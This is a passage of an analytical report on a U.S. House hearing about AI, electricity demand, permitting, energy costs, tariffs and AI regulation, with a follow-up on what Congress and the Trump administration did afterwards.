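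Schmidt has also worried about recursive self-improvement, which he treated as the danger sign in the earlier Harvard talk: "As long as the system isn't busy learning on its own, you're okay." But he wrote in his testimony that "the real magic" happens when a system learns on its own. In December 2025, he told Harvard students that somebody would eventually have to say AI had gone too far, but that nobody had agreed where that point was.

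Schmidt called in writing for talks with China to prevent accidental escalation and bioterrorism. The two countries could also use these talks to agree on a limit on self-improving AI, the development that would make the race he describes most dangerous, but he did not propose negotiating one.

### What would count as winning?

Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, pointed out that the scientists of the Manhattan Project knew they were trying to build a bomb. "What is our goal in AI?" he asked. Wang listed things that AI could do for the economy, science and the military. Bentz then asked each witness for the best argument that winning was essential, and complained that the goal was "not as clear as I would like".

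Schmidt replied that within five to ten years every American would have the equivalent of an Einstein on their phone, and asked, "What if that Einstein is a Chinese one?" That is a worry about whose products people use. A country can recover from losing a market, whereas the military defeat he had described to Weber would be irreversible. Bhatia expected a longer contest and told another member that it was "a 15-, 20-year race".

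Schmidt's later remarks moved towards this broader view. In December 2025 he told the Harvard audience that the two countries appeared to be "pursuing different paths", as China had focused less on superintelligence and was better at putting AI into everyday products. He was now more worried that other countries would adopt China's free, open models instead of America's closed ones. In *How the U.S. Can Lead*, published later that month, Schmidt (2025) described several overlapping contests, though he still thought AGI could shift the global balance of power.

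If China is on a different path, the United States may have more time than Schmidt told Congress. But China could change course, and that is a serious possibility because its companies are already close behind.

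## What lawmakers and witnesses wanted done

All four witnesses told the committee that the country needed more electricity, more transmission lines and faster permits. Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, asked whether any of them disagreed that America needed much more energy of every type, and none did. The arguments were about which plants to build, who should pay for them, and whether the Trump administration's other policies were making the job harder.

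### Permits and power lines

Bhatia's example of slow permitting was Boardman to Hemingway, a planned transmission line of about 300 miles between Oregon and Idaho. Developers had proposed it almost 20 years earlier and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on permitting, but construction had not begun. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, said the line would let the Pacific Northwest and the mountain states use each other's surplus power, adding to the usable supply without a new power plant. The Pacific Northwest needs the most power in winter, but its dams generate the most when the snow melts. The mountain states need the most in summer, for irrigation and air conditioning.

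New power plants also have to wait to join the grid. Troy Balderson, an Ohio Republican, said that in some regions projects sit in the interconnection queue for five years before anyone studies them. Schmidt called the delays "crazy".

He was just as frustrated with nuclear regulation. He said the "fast" approval time for a small reactor was 12 years and that America had none in use. That figure may cover more than the regulator's own review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a small reactor design from NuScale in May 2025 after about two years, although it had already reviewed an earlier version.

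Schmidt wanted the federal government to override the rules that hold up transmission. Federal and state agencies had asked for similar filings on Micron's project in New York, and Bhatia wanted them to stop duplicating each other's requests. He also supported the Energy Permitting Reform Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that failed in 2024. Turk endorsed only its electricity provisions. Schrier said it wasn't the bill she would have written, but promised Republicans they would have Democratic partners if they introduced a similar one.

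Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, wanted utilities to carry more power on their existing lines by using grid-enhancing technologies. Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, also supported these technologies but warned against overstating what they could do. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, was one of the few members to question the demand for electricity. He asked whether phones and other handheld devices could do some of the computing that companies planned for large data centers.

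### Which power plants to build

Most Republicans who spoke about the energy mix wanted baseload or dispatchable power. John Joyce of Pennsylvania praised a plan to turn a retired coal plant in his state into a gas plant of up to 4.5 GW for data centers. Fedorchak argued that people who call wind and solar the cheapest sources leave out the cost of new transmission and backup plants. Morgan Griffith of Virginia objected to closing coal plants early, because customers then pay for both the old plant and its replacement. He cited an estimate that 115 GW of dispatchable capacity would retire over ten years while demand grew by more than 150 GW.

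Democrats and Turk cared more about speed. Turk cited an EIA forecast that renewables and storage would make up 93 percent of the capacity added to the grid in 2025. Gas plants would take longer because turbine manufacturers had backlogs stretching beyond 2029. In his written testimony, Turk quoted John Ketchum, the head of the power company NextEra, who estimated that a new gas plant would cost about $2,400 per kilowatt, three times what his company had paid in 2022. Ketchum expected new gas plants to arrive in 2030 or later, whereas a solar project takes 18 months. NextEra builds a lot of wind and solar, so he had an interest in the comparison, but the company also operates 26 GW of gas plants.

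The 93 percent figure overstates the contribution of renewables because it includes batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it, and counts solar panels at their maximum output. The EIA expected the 32 GW of solar planned for 2025 to add only 73 TWh, equivalent to a constant supply of about 8 GW. Turk was right about what developers could build quickly, but this doesn't show what the whole system costs, as Fedorchak argued. Turk didn't give her a figure that included transmission and backup.

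Schmidt agreed with parts of both positions. When Joyce suggested that renewables couldn't provide baseload power, he replied, "Not correct. I am sorry, sir." He said that renewables with batteries now cost about the same as new natural gas, and he told Fedorchak that renewable subsidies were fine as long as oil and gas had subsidies too. He also wanted more gas plants and pipelines. He answered "Yes" when Fedorchak asked whether the country should stop retiring plants that were still somewhat economic, and he told Griffith that gas should replace coal in the long run.

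When Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, raised the turbine backlog, Schmidt suggested that America "just buy" the solar panels China was allegedly dumping on the world market.

These positions are compatible if coal plants stay open until something can replace them. But Schmidt was too confident about batteries. He told Fedorchak that the storage problem had "largely been solved", but in his written testimony he asked for investment in long-duration storage. Most batteries on the grid can run for only a few hours, enough to help on a summer evening but not through a week with little sun or wind. He also told Joyce that renewables might meet only 25 or 30 percent of the need. His case for building every kind of energy source is stronger than his case that renewables and batteries can do the same job as gas.

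### Can AI repay its emissions?

Schmidt told Guthrie he expected AI's discoveries to make up for the fossil fuels that data centers burn now. If gas plants supplied all of his 96 GW around the clock, they would emit roughly 340 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, assuming 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. That is about 7 percent of America's current emissions from energy. Leaks of methane, the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas, would add to the warming.

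As an example of what AI could save, Schmidt said Google had once applied its own AI to data centers designed by its best engineers, and the AI improved on their work by 15 percent. Grid operators could use similar methods to predict demand and waste less power. But these savings lower emissions only if companies don't use the saved power for more computing.

Timing is a bigger problem. Schmidt told the committee that energy infrastructure lasts 40 years, so a gas plant that opens in 2030 could still be running in 2070. If its owner closes it early because AI has led to a better technology, customers may have to pay for both plants, as Griffith complained. Even a technology discovered with AI will need permits and grid connections.

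Schmidt's claim is a promise, and he gave no amount or date by which to judge it. Peters made a more definite proposal to work with Republicans on natural gas if they agreed to regulate methane leaks. He said the industry was open to such regulation.

### Who pays for the new power?

Turk estimated that repealing two tax credits for new low-emission power, 45Y and 48E, would cost the average household $140 to $220 more a year. In Texas, New York and four other states the increase would exceed $400. In later answers he usually mentioned only the $220. Turk took the range from a review of several studies by Energy Innovation, a climate policy think tank. He also cited the research firm Rhodium Group, which expected an increase of $111 to $184 a year by 2030, but that estimate includes the effect of weaker pollution standards. Both estimates cover only energy costs, so they leave out what people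 would save as taxpayers if the credits ended.

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was more concerned with the cost of connecting data centers. She said that some families in New York were paying $1,200 a month for energy, and asked Turk whether a utility that built a substation to connect gas power for an AI data center would typically pass the cost on to its customers. He first talked about the tax credits, but when she asked again whether the increases would end up in people's bills, he said, "That is exactly right." Castor had already entered into the record a Harvard Law School report suggesting that utilities were shifting technology companies' costs to the public through rates and secret contracts.

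Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, asked Schmidt whether keeping the tax credits was the most important thing Congress could do about prices. "I want more supply," Schmidt replied. He thought Congress should encourage competition and leave prices alone. More supply can make power cheaper, but it doesn't determine who pays for a substation. State regulators decide much of that when they approve a utility's rates, and they can require data centers to pay separately for what those centers need.

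Evidence since the hearing suggests that data centers can raise or lower electricity bills. In 2025 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in the states where demand had grown most since 2019. Utilities there could spread the fixed cost of the grid over more sales. But the independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, estimated that existing and expected data centers had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough power plants for the year starting in June 2025.

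These findings are consistent, because a new data center can lower other people's bills if the grid has spare capacity and raise them if it doesn't. The first study also covers years before most of the AI boom. Schmidt's answer therefore works best where companies can build new supply as quickly as data centers arrive, and he complained that in much of the country they can't. In January 2026 the Trump administration and several governors urged PJM to hold a special auction in which technology companies would pay for new power plants.

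### Tariffs, research and immigration

President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs a week before the hearing, and Democrats raised them repeatedly. Turk said he could not think of a worse policy for anyone who wanted to power AI quickly, because tariffs raised costs and made it hard to plan. Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, cited an estimate that they could make data centers 30 percent more expensive to build. Schmidt said tariffs are tax increases, which slow progress and lead to inflation. Cliff Bentz defended the tariffs as an attempt to bring back manufacturing.

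Schmidt was most critical of the administration on science. It wanted to cap research grants' payments for university overhead at 15 percent, and he warned that the damage to American research would last 50 years. He said that if the government objected to particular programs, it should cut those.

Schmidt also called it "insane" to keep talented people out of the country. Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed out that *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, had eight authors, seven of them immigrants. He asked whether America could beat China in AI if the administration kept treating foreign students and universities as it was. Schmidt said no. American companies are still ahead in December 2026, which is only weak evidence against him because researchers take years to train and the effects of losing them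 may come later.

### Rules for AI

Schmidt asked for "light touch" regulation. When Robert Latta asked what he meant, Schmidt said he wanted the government to know in detail what China was doing, through something like a safety institute that could handle classified information. He also thought an agreement to keep the government aware of what American companies were doing was "probably a good thing". He said the companies were already trying hard to make their models safe, and that he belonged to a group that discussed the subject every week.

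He supported stricter rules in a few areas. He wanted to raise the minimum age in the federal law on children's online privacy from 13 to 16, and he backed a bill against sexual deepfakes that the committee had passed the day before. Near the end, Schrier asked what other guardrails he would suggest, but no time was left, so he agreed to answer in writing.

Turk wanted the government to require testing before companies release a model. He argued mainly that AI companies don't employ nuclear weapons specialists, so they may not recognize an answer that would help a terrorist build a bomb. Experts at the national laboratories would know what to look for. Some companies already cooperated voluntarily, but Turk thought testing was too important to leave up to them, since a model is very hard to recall once it is public.

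Under Schmidt's agreement, officials would learn what a company is building, but they wouldn't necessarily be able to stop a release. Turk's requirement might let them do so, though he didn't say what should happen if a model failed.

Wang's priority was a single federal standard that would override state laws. He said AI companies could not comply with 50 sets of rules because they often build one large model and sell it everywhere. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, counted 958 AI bills pending in state legislatures and worried most about start-ups that can't afford lawyers. Wang wanted the federal rules to depend on how people use AI, with closer scrutiny in fields such as medicine and finance. The government could often apply those industries' existing rules and fill any gaps.

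Their proposals are compatible, because a federal standard could include the testing that Turk wanted. But Wang also told Obernolte that the industry needed one clear standard, "whatever it may be". If Congress overrides state laws before it agrees on what should replace them, there could be no standard at all. Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican, told Wang to be careful what he asked for, because a federal regulator could become "a very ugly big brother".

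### What the government did next

Congress tried to override state AI laws soon after the hearing, but the idea was older. Six days before the hearing, Thierer (2025) had proposed a pause in AI regulation to the committee's working group on privacy, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. In May, Republicans on the committee backed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their AI laws, as part of the budget bill. Schrier (2025) called the ban "a giant gift to Big Tech" in *Rep. Schrier Opening at Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. On 16 May, the National Association of Attorneys General sent House leaders a letter opposing the ban, signed by forty state attorneys general. The U.S. House of Representatives (2025) lists the letter in the record of a June hearing.

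The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

The budget law, which Trump signed on 4 July 2025, also changed the tax credits that Turk had defended. Wind and solar developers could still claim them if they began construction within a year or had projects running by the end of 2027. Nuclear, geothermal and storage projects kept the full credits if they began construction by the end of 2033. This was close to Fedorchak's view that the government should favor power that operators can call on when needed. The law also restricted the use of Chinese components, contrary to Schmidt's advice on solar panels. Bhatia got part of what he wanted, because Congress raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent but didn't extend it.

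On permits, Trump ordered the nuclear regulator in May 2025 to decide on new reactors within 18 months. In December, the House passed the SPEED Act, which would shorten environmental reviews and limit lawsuits against projects. Idaho Power began building the Boardman to Hemingway transmission line in 2025, two decades after the first proposal.

In October 2025 the energy secretary asked federal regulators to speed up grid connections for data centers and other large users. That could help data centers open sooner, but it doesn't by itself clear the queue of power plants that Schmidt and Balderson complained about. If data centers connect faster than new plants do, shortages could get worse.

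The government has also moved towards testing AI models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the top models up to 30 days early, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). That sounds like the agreement Schmidt had in mind. But also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Companies therefore face something closer to Turk's requirement, though Congress has not written the rules for it.
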